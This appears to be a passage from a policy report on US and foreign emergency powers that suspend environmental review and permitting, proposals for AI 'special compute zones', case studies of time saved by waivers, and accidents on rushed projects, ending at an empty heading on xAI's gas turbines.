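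The order required final rules by November 23, 2026. In September, Nieh said the overhaul would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The agency aimed to have its main licensing package ready for the commissioners' final review around the end of 2026. Zhang reports that the Energy Department moved faster, dropping ALARA in 2025 without asking for public comment. The department's rules cover a pilot program for reactors built outside normal NRC licensing.

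### Better engineering within a code

Builders can sometimes replace a fixed waiting period with a measurement. Suppose a specification makes crews wait three days before they load a new concrete floor, because the mix reaches the required strength in that time at 20°C. Sensors inside the floor can track its maturity, which in a simple version is

*M* = sum of (*T* − *T*₀) · Δ*t*

where *T* is the concrete's temperature, *T*₀ the temperature at which hardening nearly stops, and Δ*t* each interval of time. If *T*₀ is 0°C, three days at 20°C gives 1,440 degree-hours. Concrete at 30°C gets there in two days, so the crew can start a day early. At 10°C it takes six days, and a crew that followed the three-day rule would load the floor too soon.

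Waiving the three-day wait would let both crews start at once, but neither floor would be ready. The sensors save less time, but they do it without starting work on a floor that isn't ready, and builders in any country can use them if the local code accepts the method.

Sensors can't shorten every wait. Hydrogen trapped in a weld can crack some high-strength steels a day or more after the metal cools, so inspectors may have to wait 48 hours before checking the weld. Acoustic sensors can detect a crack as it forms, but a weld with no detected cracking after ten hours could still crack after 40. To shorten the wait safely, engineers would have to keep the hydrogen out or drive it off with heat, then show by testing that the cracks no longer appear.

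Regulators also have to allow such evidence. Under the NRC's existing rules, a designer who wants to exceed a fixed temperature or pressure limit generally needs an exemption, even with good test data. The July proposal would let applicants justify a different limit in the ordinary application if they keep adequate safety margins and backup protection. An applicant with a better reactor could then avoid spending months seeking an exemption, while one without the test data would still have to meet the old limit.

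## Legal powers that suspend review and permitting

An exemption from a reactor's pressure limit frees one applicant from one rule, but in an emergency governments can suspend a whole review or permit. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* depend on how far such powers reach. No single US law lets a president waive most of the rules a factory has to meet, but officials have various narrower powers.

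| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can suspend | Duration | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | A declared emergency | President | Nothing by itself | One year, renewable | Judges rarely question the declaration |
| Emergency environmental review | No time for a normal review | The reviewing agency | The usual steps and timetable | One review | Yes |
| Emergency water permit | Danger to life or property, or sudden hardship | Army Corps of Engineers | The usual permit procedure | One application | Yes |
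| Endangered species exemption | No reasonable alternative, or national security | A committee of officials | Federal agencies' duty to protect listed species | Can be permanent | Yes |
| Clean Air Act exemption | No available technology, and national security | President | Limits on toxic air pollutants | Two years, renewable | Unsettled |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or a power emergency | Energy Department | Plant closures and conflicting environmental limits | 90 days if it overrides environmental limits, renewable | Yes |
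| Defense Production Act | National defense | President and chosen agencies | The order of deliveries, and perhaps state law | Until the act expires | Yes |
| Border-barrier waiver | Building barriers near the border | Homeland Security secretary | All legal requirements | No fixed limit | Constitutional claims only |

### The energy emergency

Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president access to emergency powers in other statutes, but doesn't suspend any rule by itself. The president has to say which of those powers the government will use. For example, a president can suspend the Davis-Bacon wage rules during a national emergency, as George W. Bush did after Hurricane Katrina. Congress can end an emergency early, but it normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to overcome a veto.

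President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and told agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects. The order covers oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and several other sources, but not wind or solar. A gas plant for a data center might qualify, but the data center itself isn't an energy project. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced another emergency in August 2026, over the security of the power grid.

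Fifteen states sued in May 2025. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Energy Emergency Executive Order*, they object to agencies using the executive order to cut short reviews that protect water, endangered species and historic places. They also say there is no energy emergency. Seventeen other states, including Texas, asked to file a brief supporting the government, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Washington v. Trump* (2026).

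The government wants the court to dismiss the case, calling the states' claims of harm "speculative" and arguing that they are attacking guidance documents that haven't injured them (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* describes a hearing in autumn 2026 at which the judge was still weighing that request. The judge said the case raised the wider problem of how courts should handle one presidential directive that leads to hundreds of agency decisions. In August, an appeals court had already rejected a challenge to Trump's energy orders by young climate activists (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge of Trump energy orders*). Opponents may do better by suing over a single permit, because they can more easily show whom it harms.

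### Reviews in 14 and 28 days

NEPA has no general exemption for emergencies. For decades, rules from the Council on Environmental Quality let agencies make "alternative arrangements" when a project couldn't wait. These arrangements changed the steps of the review without canceling it. Since the council withdrew those rules in 2025, agencies have relied on emergency provisions in their own procedures.

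The Interior Department used its provisions in April 2025 to set new timetables for energy and critical mineral projects. It planned to finish an environmental assessment in 14 days and a full impact statement in about 28, with roughly ten days for public comment. Developers have to ask for these timetables.

A 28-day review can be thorough if the government has already surveyed the site, but otherwise the Interior Department has to decide without seasonal wildlife data. Opponents could still ask a court to find the review inadequate, though judges have given agencies more deference since the Seven County decision. The timetables apply only to Interior's own decisions, such as whether a pipeline may cross public land, and not to state air permits or county zoning votes.

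The Army Corps of Engineers has a separate emergency procedure for permits to fill wetlands. Its rules define an emergency as an unacceptable hazard to life, a significant loss of property, or an immediate and unforeseen economic hardship that the normal process would be too slow to prevent. This definition clearly covers a broken levee, but it is much harder to see how it would cover a developer's wish to open a data center a year early.

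In February 2025, the Corps told Connecticut that it intended to set up emergency procedures across New England because of the energy order, according to UConn (2026). A list of projects then disappeared from its permitting database, which left the agency's plans for them unclear. In *Washington v. Trump*, the states ask the court to block such procedures, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Even with an emergency permit, a developer generally needs the state to certify that the project meets state water quality standards.

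### Exemptions for species and air pollution

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies from approving a project that is likely to jeopardize a listed species. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", can grant an exemption. It normally has to find that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species. But if the defense secretary finds that national security requires an exemption, the committee must grant it.

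No defense secretary had used that power until March 2026, when Pete Hegseth asked for an exemption covering oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee agreed unanimously, granting the first exemption of any kind in more than 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Hegseth's finding focused on lawsuits over the government's species reviews, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* explains. The groups challenging the exemption respond in their complaint that production was already at record levels with the protections in place, according to Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*.

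On June 25, a federal court threw out an older challenge to the species reviews because the committee's exemption had superseded those reviews, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Lawsuits against the exemption itself were still pending. If the exemption survives, a future defense secretary could plausibly make the same finding for AI data centers. An exemption would do little for a private project with no federal involvement.

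Under the Clean Air Act, the president can exempt a plant from limits on toxic pollutants for two years at a time if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. Trump granted exemptions to dozens of coal plants in 2025 and later to chemical plants. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the technology was already in use. The exemption power doesn't cover construction permits, so a developer still needs one from the state to build a new gas plant.

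### Emergency orders for power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a power plant to run, or facilities to connect temporarily, during a war or an electricity emergency. An order that conflicts with an environmental limit overrides that limit, but expires within 90 days unless the department renews it.

The department had used this power mainly for short crises such as storms until May 2025, when it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was about to retire, to stay open. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) describes similar orders that followed for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. Utility Dive reported that the orders covered six plants with about 4,300 megawatts of capacity when the department first defended them in court, and that the department had renewed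 every order that expired.

On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against the first Campbell order in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. It held that the department may use the power only when a substantial risk of shortage calls for immediate action "by DOE in particular", rather than by the states. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had already approved a plan to replace Campbell, and the court found that the department's reasons didn't justify overriding it.

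On November 13, the Department of Energy issued a seventh order to keep Michigan's Campbell coal plant open, despite court objections. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the owner has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, or about $17 million a month since the first order. Environmental groups are considering further legal action. A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

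Campbell shows that officials can extend a 90-day power well past a year, even after losing in court, but the power is still a poor basis for new construction. A lender who expects repayment over 20 years can't rely on an order that may lapse in 90 days, and no order can increase how much electricity a power line can safely carry. Complying with an order also costs money, and Campbell's owner joined the lawsuit to protect its right to recover that cost from customers.

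### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.

Title I could move a favored project to the front of an equipment backlog by delaying other customers. Suppose a manufacturer makes 20 gigawatts of turbines a year and the government gives priority to a 5-gigawatt order. The order takes three months of output, so every other customer waits three months longer. If ten such projects all have priority, the last one waits two and a half years.

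A California oil pipeline has become the main test of whether the act can also override state law. The pipeline had been closed since a 2015 spill, and a court settlement required state fire officials to approve any restart. On March 13, 2026, the Energy Department directed the pipeline's new owner, Sable Offshore, to restart it, and Sable did so the next day (Oil & Gas Journal's *Trump orders restart of California offshore oil transport* (2026)).

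Judges have disagreed about what the order allows:

- In April, a state judge kept an injunction against the restart in force and ruled that an order under the act doesn't let a company break other laws, as the Miami Herald reported.
- In July, federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit over county permits. She read the act as a power to put some contracts ahead of others, and Sable hadn't shown that any contract had to give way.
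- In August, federal judge Stephen Wilson ruled that the order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the onshore line, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*.

Wilson also fined Sable for restarting parts of the system without the state approval that the settlement required. The fine was $1.45 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge backs federal authority over Sable pipeline but fines company $1.45M* (2026).

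California appealed immediately, and the federal government's brief was due on October 16. Legal experts cited in Goldberg (2026), *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the act can override state rules on energy projects. If higher courts agree with Wilson, a federal order might let a developer build a power plant or pipeline over a state's objections. Law professor James Coleman told Goldberg that even then, states would keep the permitting powers that federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act give them.

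Wilson's reading could also affect people injured by a project. The act protects companies from some damages claims when they obey an order, and Wilson rejected the view that this protection can never cover injury claims.

The administration has prepared to use the act more widely. A September executive order lets the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers under it, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). But most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them again. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced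 up to $150 million in Title III funding on October 8, so the administration evidently believed it could still spend that money. A scenario that relies on the act for several years has to assume that Congress keeps renewing it.

### The border-barrier waiver

In the REAL ID Act of 2005, Congress gave one official, the secretary of homeland security, the power to waive "all legal requirements" that the secretary considers it necessary to waive to build barriers and roads near the border quickly. The secretary doesn't have to declare an emergency or consult anyone about the decision, and the decision takes effect when the government publishes it.

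The act also limits lawsuits by giving challengers 60 days to sue, allowing only claims that a waiver violates the Constitution, and restricting appeals to the Supreme Court, which may decline to hear the case. Secretaries from both parties have used the power to set aside dozens of laws at a time, including NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, along with related state and local rules. Courts have rejected several claims that Congress gave away too much of its authority.

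Even with this waiver, the government has had to buy land or condemn it in court and pay compensation, because much of the Texas border is private property. Contractors still need steel and access to remote sites. The power covers only barriers and roads near the border, so the secretary couldn't use it for a robot factory in Ohio.

### Germany, the European Union and China

When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Germany's parliament passed a law to speed up a specific list of liquefied natural gas terminals and pipelines. Authorities had to skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals if faster approval would help significantly in a gas crisis, but onshore terminals still needed one. The public got one week to inspect the documents and another week to object. Lawsuits went straight to the Federal Administrative Court and didn't automatically stop construction.

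The law left many safety and environmental rules in place, and it generally allowed the terminals to import fossil gas only until the end of 2043. Because parliament had named the projects, officials couldn't apply the law to a factory of their choice.

The European Union's emergency regulation of December 2022 covered types of technology across all member states. National governments adopted it through the EU's Council, using a treaty provision for supply crises that doesn't require a vote in the European Parliament. The regulation gave authorities three months to approve solar panels on buildings and other artificial structures, and six months to approve upgrades to existing renewable plants. It also let governments exempt individual projects from environmental assessment in areas they had already assessed as a whole. It applied for 18 months, and governments extended parts of it until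 June 2025.

China's ordinary approval system already gives officials much of the control that Western governments seek in an emergency. Investors in most industries only have to register a project with the local government, while nuclear plants and some other large projects need approval from higher levels of government. The state owns urban land, and local officials can prepare a site and much of its paperwork before an investor arrives. Chinese law requires environmental assessments, but authorities must decide on a full report within 60 days of receiving it. Residents and environmental groups also have less chance of stopping a project in court than those in the United States.

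The same control lets China's central government stop projects quickly. For example, it has barred new steel plants unless their owners close old ones. Chinese local governments may also become much less helpful if the central government changes its priorities. An analyst who uses Chinese construction times in a US scenario therefore also assumes China's division of power.

### Proposals for special compute zones

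In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress proposes zones where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Five gigawatts is about six times the power capacity of the computing equipment that Epoch AI counted at Abilene in November 2026. An official in charge of AI infrastructure would choose the sites. In return for federal help, companies would have to protect their systems against foreign spies and saboteurs.

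Fist relies mostly on powers that already exist. Title I of the Defense Production Act would give the zones priority for turbines, transformers and switchgear, and Title III would provide loans for new kinds of power plant. Agencies would use emergency environmental review and the national security exemption from endangered species rules. The plan would also add categorical exclusions for work with little environmental effect, such as design and buying materials.

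Parts of Fist's proposal look stronger now than when it was made. The Gulf exemption shows that a defense secretary can get an endangered species exemption within weeks, though a court could still overturn it. But the emergency review rule that Fist cites is no longer in force. Agencies' own provisions still require an emergency, and a ten-year plan to build data centers does not clearly qualify as one.

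Fist also wants to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities under a Title III clause that lets the government make certain purchases "without regard" to limits in existing law. Building a power plant without an environmental review goes much further than buying something without following the usual purchasing rules, and opponents would almost certainly sue. The D.C. Circuit's treatment of the Campbell order suggests judges may be wary of using an old emergency power as a substitute for long-term planning.

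Another part of the plan would use protections for classified information to shield projects from legal challenges. Those protections can keep documents secret, but they don't remove the agency's duty to study the project. They could also prevent neighbors from learning the study's findings.

Local governments have less control over projects on federal land, but as Fist acknowledges, NEPA applies there automatically. A developer might therefore avoid a county moratorium but have to wait for a federal review. State air and water permits generally apply on federal land too.

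### What a zone would need from Congress

Existing legal powers could support a zone with shorter federal reviews and priority access to equipment, but not one where most rules no longer apply.

| Obstacle | What officials can do now | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | Shorten it in an emergency | A waiver for the zone |
| Endangered species | Exempt federal actions for national security | An exemption for purely private projects |
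| Air permits | Briefly relax some toxic pollution limits | A waiver of construction permits |
| State and local refusals | Possibly override them for defense orders | A clear override |
| Grid connection | Issue temporary orders | Lasting power to order connections and divide costs |
| Equipment backlog | Put the zone first in line | Nothing, while the Defense Production Act is in force |
| Workplace safety | Grant six-month exemptions for national defense | A longer exemption |

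The last row refers to a provision of the Occupational Safety and Health Act that lets the labor secretary exempt employers from safety rules to avoid serious harm to national defense. An exemption can last more than six months only if workers are notified and offered a hearing.

Congress could fill most of these gaps by copying the border waiver. The new law would have to define the zone, name an official, and explicitly authorize that official to set aside state and local rules as well as federal ones. It would also have to protect a factory's approvals after the waiver ends, since few investors would pay for a plant that might become illegal in five years. Limits on lawsuits would speed up projects in the zone but leave people with fewer ways to challenge a dangerous plant.

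A president couldn't create such a zone just by declaring an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

Even Congress can't remove every obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay for land it takes, so the zone would need money and a way to settle price disputes. Congress can override a state's siting law, but it can't order state employees to run a federal permit program. If the zone quickly needed a permit that states normally issue, a federal agency would have to hire people to issue it or Congress would have to drop the requirement.

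A state could remove several of these obstacles without Congress. Its legislature could exempt the zone from state siting rules and local zoning, and many governors can suspend some state rules in an emergency. In Texas, the governor can suspend procedures that would delay the response to a disaster, but each disaster declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it. Neither the governor nor the legislature could waive the federal requirements for the state's air permits, so a gas plant in the zone would still need a permit that meets the Clean Air Act.

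## How much time suspended rules have saved

Many projects that finished quickly after a government suspended rules also had large bonuses, night crews, or equipment already built. Supporters usually credit the suspension with the full difference between a project's duration and the norm for such projects. A but-for test would remove only the waiver and keep everything else the same. Nobody can rerun a project under the old rules, so the time saved has to be estimated as a range.

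### Two highways and a bridge

On January 17, 1994, an earthquake brought down two bridges on the Santa Monica Freeway in Los Angeles. Governor Pete Wilson suspended the normal bidding and environmental review rules, and the contractor, C.C. Myers, was at work by early February. The contract allowed 140 days, with a $200,000 bonus for each day early and an equal penalty for each day late. Crews worked around the clock and finished in 66 days. The bonus came to $14.8 million, almost as much as the company's original bid. The freeway reopened 85 days after the earthquake.

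The waiver only allowed work to start sooner. Advertising and awarding an ordinary state contract might have taken another two to five months. California had already suspended the rules when it set the 140-day deadline, so the 74 days saved against that deadline came from the bonus and the extra crews.

Philadelphia's repair was even faster. A burning tanker truck brought down part of Interstate 95 on June 11, 2023, and six lanes reopened 12 days later. Governor Josh Shapiro suspended state purchasing rules, and a contractor who was already working on the highway nearby took the job. Engineers also saved time by filling the gap with lightweight aggregate made from recycled glass and paving over it before replacing the bridge. The 12 days cover only this temporary road, and work on the permanent bridge continued into 2024. The waiver may have saved between two weeks and three months. The low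 figure is plausible because Pennsylvania's ordinary law already allows emergency purchases.

A container ship knocked down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on March 26, 2024. The replacement also got federal environmental approval quickly, under a categorical exclusion that the Federal Highway Administration approved that July, and Maryland chose a contractor in August. But in November 2025 the state said the new bridge would open in late 2030, two years later than first planned, and would cost more than twice the original estimate.

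The slow part is designing and building a bridge with a longer main span and deep-water foundations. A full environmental impact statement might have taken two more years, but engineers could have done much of the design in the meantime. The exclusion therefore saved between zero and about 20 months on a project that will take more than six years.

### Why repairs are a poor guide to new construction

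A state repairing a highway already owns the land, knows the soil and has the old drawings, and hardly anyone argues that the road shouldn't exist. The developer of a new factory has to find a site, design the building and persuade neighbors who may not want it. Suspending the bidding rules doesn't shorten any of those steps.

Speed is also worth far more in a repair than in most new construction. California officials estimated that the closed freeway was costing the local economy about $1 million a day, so a bonus of $200,000 a day was cheap. A company opening one more warehouse would rarely pay double to finish ten weeks early.

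Emergency projects also take workers and materials from other jobs. Myers could hire hundreds of workers and get steel quickly because only a few bridges had collapsed. If a thousand projects had offered the same bonus that spring, they would mostly have been bidding against each other for the same workers and steel. In a post-AGI scenario, capable robots would ease the shortage of workers but not of steel.

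Finally, people remember fast repairs better than slow ones. People who argue for suspending rules cite Philadelphia's 12-day repair much more often than Baltimore's six-year rebuild, even though the Baltimore bridge is closer in size to the projects in most scenarios.

### A gas terminal that was already afloat

New construction gives better evidence, and Germany's first liquefied natural gas terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, is probably the most impressive case. Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the plan on February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the terminal opened on December 17. The law that Germany passed that spring let the project skip the environmental impact assessment.

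The most complicated part of the terminal, a ship that turns liquefied natural gas back into gas, already existed. The German government chartered the *Höegh Esperanza*, which was built in 2018. Uniper, the energy company in charge, had planned a terminal at the same port a few years earlier but dropped it for lack of customers. Crews extended an existing jetty, driving the first pile on May 5, before the new law took effect, and finishing 194 days later. They also laid about 16 miles of pipeline to the gas network. Once the permits were settled, the opening date depended on how quickly crews could finish the jetty and the pipeline.

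With the same ship and money but an ordinary review, the terminal would probably have opened one to two years later. Using a ship instead of building onshore also saved time. An onshore terminal at Stade came under the same law, but when work began in 2024, its owners planned to open it in 2027.

### Tesla in Shanghai and Brandenburg

Tesla built similar factories in China and Germany within about three years of each other, so people often compare them to measure how much time German permitting adds. In Shanghai, Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and reached trial production about eight months later. The city provided flat, cleared land, Chinese banks provided loans, and officials approved the plans in stages so crews could start on the foundations early. Tesla also reused car and production-line designs it already understood.

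In Brandenburg, near Berlin, Tesla started clearing trees in February 2020 and opened its factory 25 months later, in March 2022. The extra 17 months can't simply be blamed on permits, because Brandenburg let Tesla build at its own risk under a series of provisional approvals, so most of the construction happened during the review. Courts briefly stopped the tree clearing. Tesla also added a battery factory to its plans, so the authorities had to consult the public again.

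Tesla had hoped to start production in July 2021. The factory was nearly finished by that autumn, but the final permit didn't arrive until March 4, 2022. A waiver would have saved about eight months if the factory could have met the July date, or about three if the production lines wouldn't have been ready until December. Either figure is less than half of the gap with Shanghai. The pandemic, newer production methods and differences between the construction crews could all explain part of the rest.

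### A uranium mine approved in 14 days

The Velvet-Wood mine in Utah was the first project to go through the Interior Department's 14-day review, which sped up one of the several approvals the mine needed. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Approves Utah Uranium-Vanadium Mine to Strengthen U.S. Mineral Security* (2025) announced the approval on May 23, 2025. The project was easy to review quickly because it reopens an old underground mine and disturbs only three new acres. The developer, Anfield Resources Holding Corp, submitted its plan as an update to one an earlier operator had filed for the same mine.

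Anfield still needed permission from Utah. It broke ground on November 6, weeks after getting its last state construction permit, and hoped to start production in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Anfield breaks ground at Utah uranium mine*. It then needed a separate federal explosives permit, which arrived in June 2026, according to a company release on Stockwatch (2026). The first underground blast came in late August, 15 months after the 14-day review.

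Much of the mine is still full of water. Lacostales (2026), in *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*, reports that Anfield planned 60 days of testing and then two to three months of pumping to empty the wider workings. The company did not repeat its target of producing by the end of 2026. In September, it was still waiting for the state to approve its discharge of treated water, which it hoped to begin in the second week of November, according to a later release on Stockwatch. Even on that schedule, pumping would last until January or February 2027. Tomesco (2026), in *SW US*, reports that the company also wants to raise at least $50 million to refurbish the mill that would process the ore.

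An ordinary environmental assessment can take up to a year. If Anfield's had taken six months, it would have ended in November 2025, about when the company broke ground anyway, so the fast review would have saved almost nothing. If it had taken the full year, the fast review would have saved about six months, possibly less if the company had used the extra time to arrange its water permits and financing.

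### Test reactors by July 4

President Trump's May 2025 order on reactor testing set a more ambitious target. It called for a pilot program of at least three reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of reaching criticality, or a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by July 4, 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Streamlines Nuclear Reactor Testing*, 2025). The Energy Department chose ten companies, which had to use their own money and sites but did not need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Nuclear News, *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects*, 2025).

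The department rewrote its safety and security standards after consulting the companies but not the public, and exempted the reactors from environmental review, according to Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). "If you bend all the rules, you can do things quickly," said Edwin Lyman, the nuclear safety expert who also opposes dropping ALARA. The department says the rules it cut were unnecessary.

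Four reactors met the deadline:

| Reactor | Company | Critical in 2026 | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | State energy lab in Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |

The order had intended at least three reactors to be outside national laboratories, but only one of the four was. Unity belonged to a follow-up program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). A fifth reactor, built by Oklo, reached criticality after the deadline and was the first to do so on private land (Patel, 2026, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*).

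Construction was fast. Valar's chief executive said its site had been empty nine months earlier (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026). Aalo's chief executive said his company had built, licensed and started its reactor in less than eight months (EnergyTech, *Happy Birthday, America*). But the reactors are tiny, and the companies had advantages besides the waiver. Antares had raised over $140 million and had a large factory, and the Air Force flew Valar's reactor to Utah.

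The milestone was also much easier to reach than commercial operation. All four reactors met the deadline at "zero power", meaning they sustained a chain reaction that produced almost no useful heat. The Mark-0 has no equipment for removing heat or making electricity, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). By late June, Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat, at most one or two percent of the 5 megawatts it was designed to produce. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the program, point out that scientists first achieved zero-power criticality in 1942, and that companies still have to show they can supply electricity reliably at a competitive cost. Antares expects to produce electricity in 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*.

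Radiant, which is aiming for full power, missed the deadline even though it didn't have to build its own test facility. Its reactor sits in one that the Idaho laboratory built around the containment of a retired reactor. The department approved Radiant's preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and the final one in October, and the company was still loading fuel in early December, according to World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026). Radiant must also complete a series of tests before running at full power for at least 150 hours. Even under the relaxed rules, reactors that more closely resemble real power plants seem to need more checking.

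Kairos Power took the ordinary licensing route for its test reactor in Tennessee. It waited from September 2021 to December 2023 for a construction permit, and it needs a second license to operate. Avoiding that route plausibly saved the pilot companies one and a half to three years. They may lose some of that time later, because they still need commercial licenses. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that the prototypes will make those later stages easier by exposing problems before a customer is paying for them. That seems likely, but no company in the program has finished the process yet.

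### What the waivers removed

The last column of this table gives the time each waiver saved as a share of the time the project would have taken without it. These savings are rough judgments based on the dates above.

| Case | Actual or expected time | Saved by the waiver alone | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica Freeway | 85 days | 2–5 months | 40–65% |
| Interstate 95, temporary road | 12 days | 2 weeks–3 months | 55–90% |
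| Key Bridge | Over 6 years | 0–20 months | 0–20% |
| Wilhelmshaven terminal | 10 months | 1–2 years | 55–70% |
| Velvet-Wood mine | At least 20 months | 0–6 months | 0–25% |
| Test reactors, to zero power | 13 months | 1.5–3 years | 60–75% |

The waivers saved a large share of the total time where little physical work remained, because a ship was already afloat, a road already had its route, or a reactor was small enough to fit in an aircraft. The share was small where construction took a long time, as in Baltimore, or where other permits and a flooded mine also delayed the project. A forecaster should therefore not apply the 70% from Wilhelmshaven to a large factory.

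Whether a waiver saves any time can depend on spare equipment. Suppose the robot factory that takes 22 weeks to build first needs two years of permits. If a transformer is already in a warehouse, waiving the permits cuts the project from 126 weeks to 22. If the developer instead has to order one on the day it applies for the permits, and delivery takes 128 weeks, the factory opens after 138 weeks with or without the waiver.

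## Accidents and harm when safeguards are skipped

Some rapid projects have killed people or left damage that will take decades to repair. But an accident on a fast project doesn't prove that a skipped safeguard caused it. We can apply the but-for test here too, by asking whether the accident would still have happened with the safeguard in place. In some cases it would have, because nobody yet understood the danger.

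### Wartime ships and plutonium

US shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The first took eight months, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks, partly because the yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them. Some of the welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. In 1946 a Navy board reported that about 970 of the nearly 4,700 welded merchant ships it examined, of all types, had fractures. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

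The steel became brittle in cold water. Cracks started at bad welds or at sharp corners, such as those of the cargo hatches. In a riveted hull, a crack often stopped at the edge of a plate, but in a welded one it could keep going.

Skipped safeguards only partly explain these failures. Many welders had little training, and in 1943 a Senate committee found that a steel company had falsified tests on ship plate. But the standard tests measured strength, not brittleness in the cold, so much of the same steel would have passed if tested properly. Building so fast mainly meant that hundreds of ships had the flaw before engineers understood it. Shipyards then rounded the hatch corners and added riveted strips to stop cracks, which greatly reduced the failures. German submarines were sinking cargo ships at the time, so stopping production for a year to study the steel would probably have led to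 far more than 26 deaths.

At Hanford, in Washington State, the builders knew about the danger but put off dealing with it. They began building the first large plutonium reactor in 1943 and had it running by September 1944. Workers put the most radioactive waste in underground tanks of ordinary carbon steel, which their designers expected to last a couple of decades. They released huge amounts of less contaminated liquid into the ground. The site now has 177 tanks, and the Energy Department assumes that more than 60 have leaked. In 2025 it estimated that the remaining cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion.

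Most of that bill comes from after the war, largely because later governments kept using the wartime shortcut. Hanford made plutonium until the late 1980s, and most of its waste dates from after the war. The first single-walled tanks were built in wartime haste, but the government kept building them until 1964 and didn't start turning tank waste into glass for disposal until October 2025.

The health effects are harder to establish. Hanford also released radioactive iodine over nearby farms, mostly in the 1940s. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had lived in the area as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. Some former residents dispute this result.

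### Australian roofs and a Chinese railway

In February 2009, the Australian government announced that it would pay for ceiling insulation to support the economy during the financial crisis. The main program began that July. Installers had been insulating roughly 70,000 existing homes a year, and they insulated about 1.1 million before the government ended the program in February 2010. Four young installers died, three from electrocution and one from heat. Investigators also linked 224 house fires to the program.

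The link between a skipped safeguard and the deaths is much stronger here than for the Liberty ships. A royal commission under Ian Hanger concluded in 2014 that the deaths would not have happened if the government had designed and run the program properly. Officials had planned to require training for every installer, but then required it only for supervisors. They also allowed foil insulation, which some crews fastened with metal staples that could pierce a live cable. Two of the four died that way, and installers in New Zealand had died in similar accidents before the program began. Turning off the power and using plastic staples would have added only minutes to each job.

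The fires are weaker evidence because they affected about one home in 5,000, and some would have happened even if installers had spread the same work over ten years.

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train near Wenzhou, in eastern China, ran into another that had almost stopped. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172. Lightning had blown a fuse in the signaling equipment, which then kept showing the track as clear. The government's investigation found that the equipment had serious design flaws and that the Railway Ministry had approved it without proper testing. It also blamed railway staff for responding badly after the signals failed.

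Signals are supposed to turn red when their equipment breaks down. Testing each circuit by cutting its power could well have exposed the flaw, and would have taken far less time than building the line. After the crash, China lowered train speeds and suspended approvals for new lines, so the shortcut also delayed railways not involved in the accident.

### xAI's gas turbines

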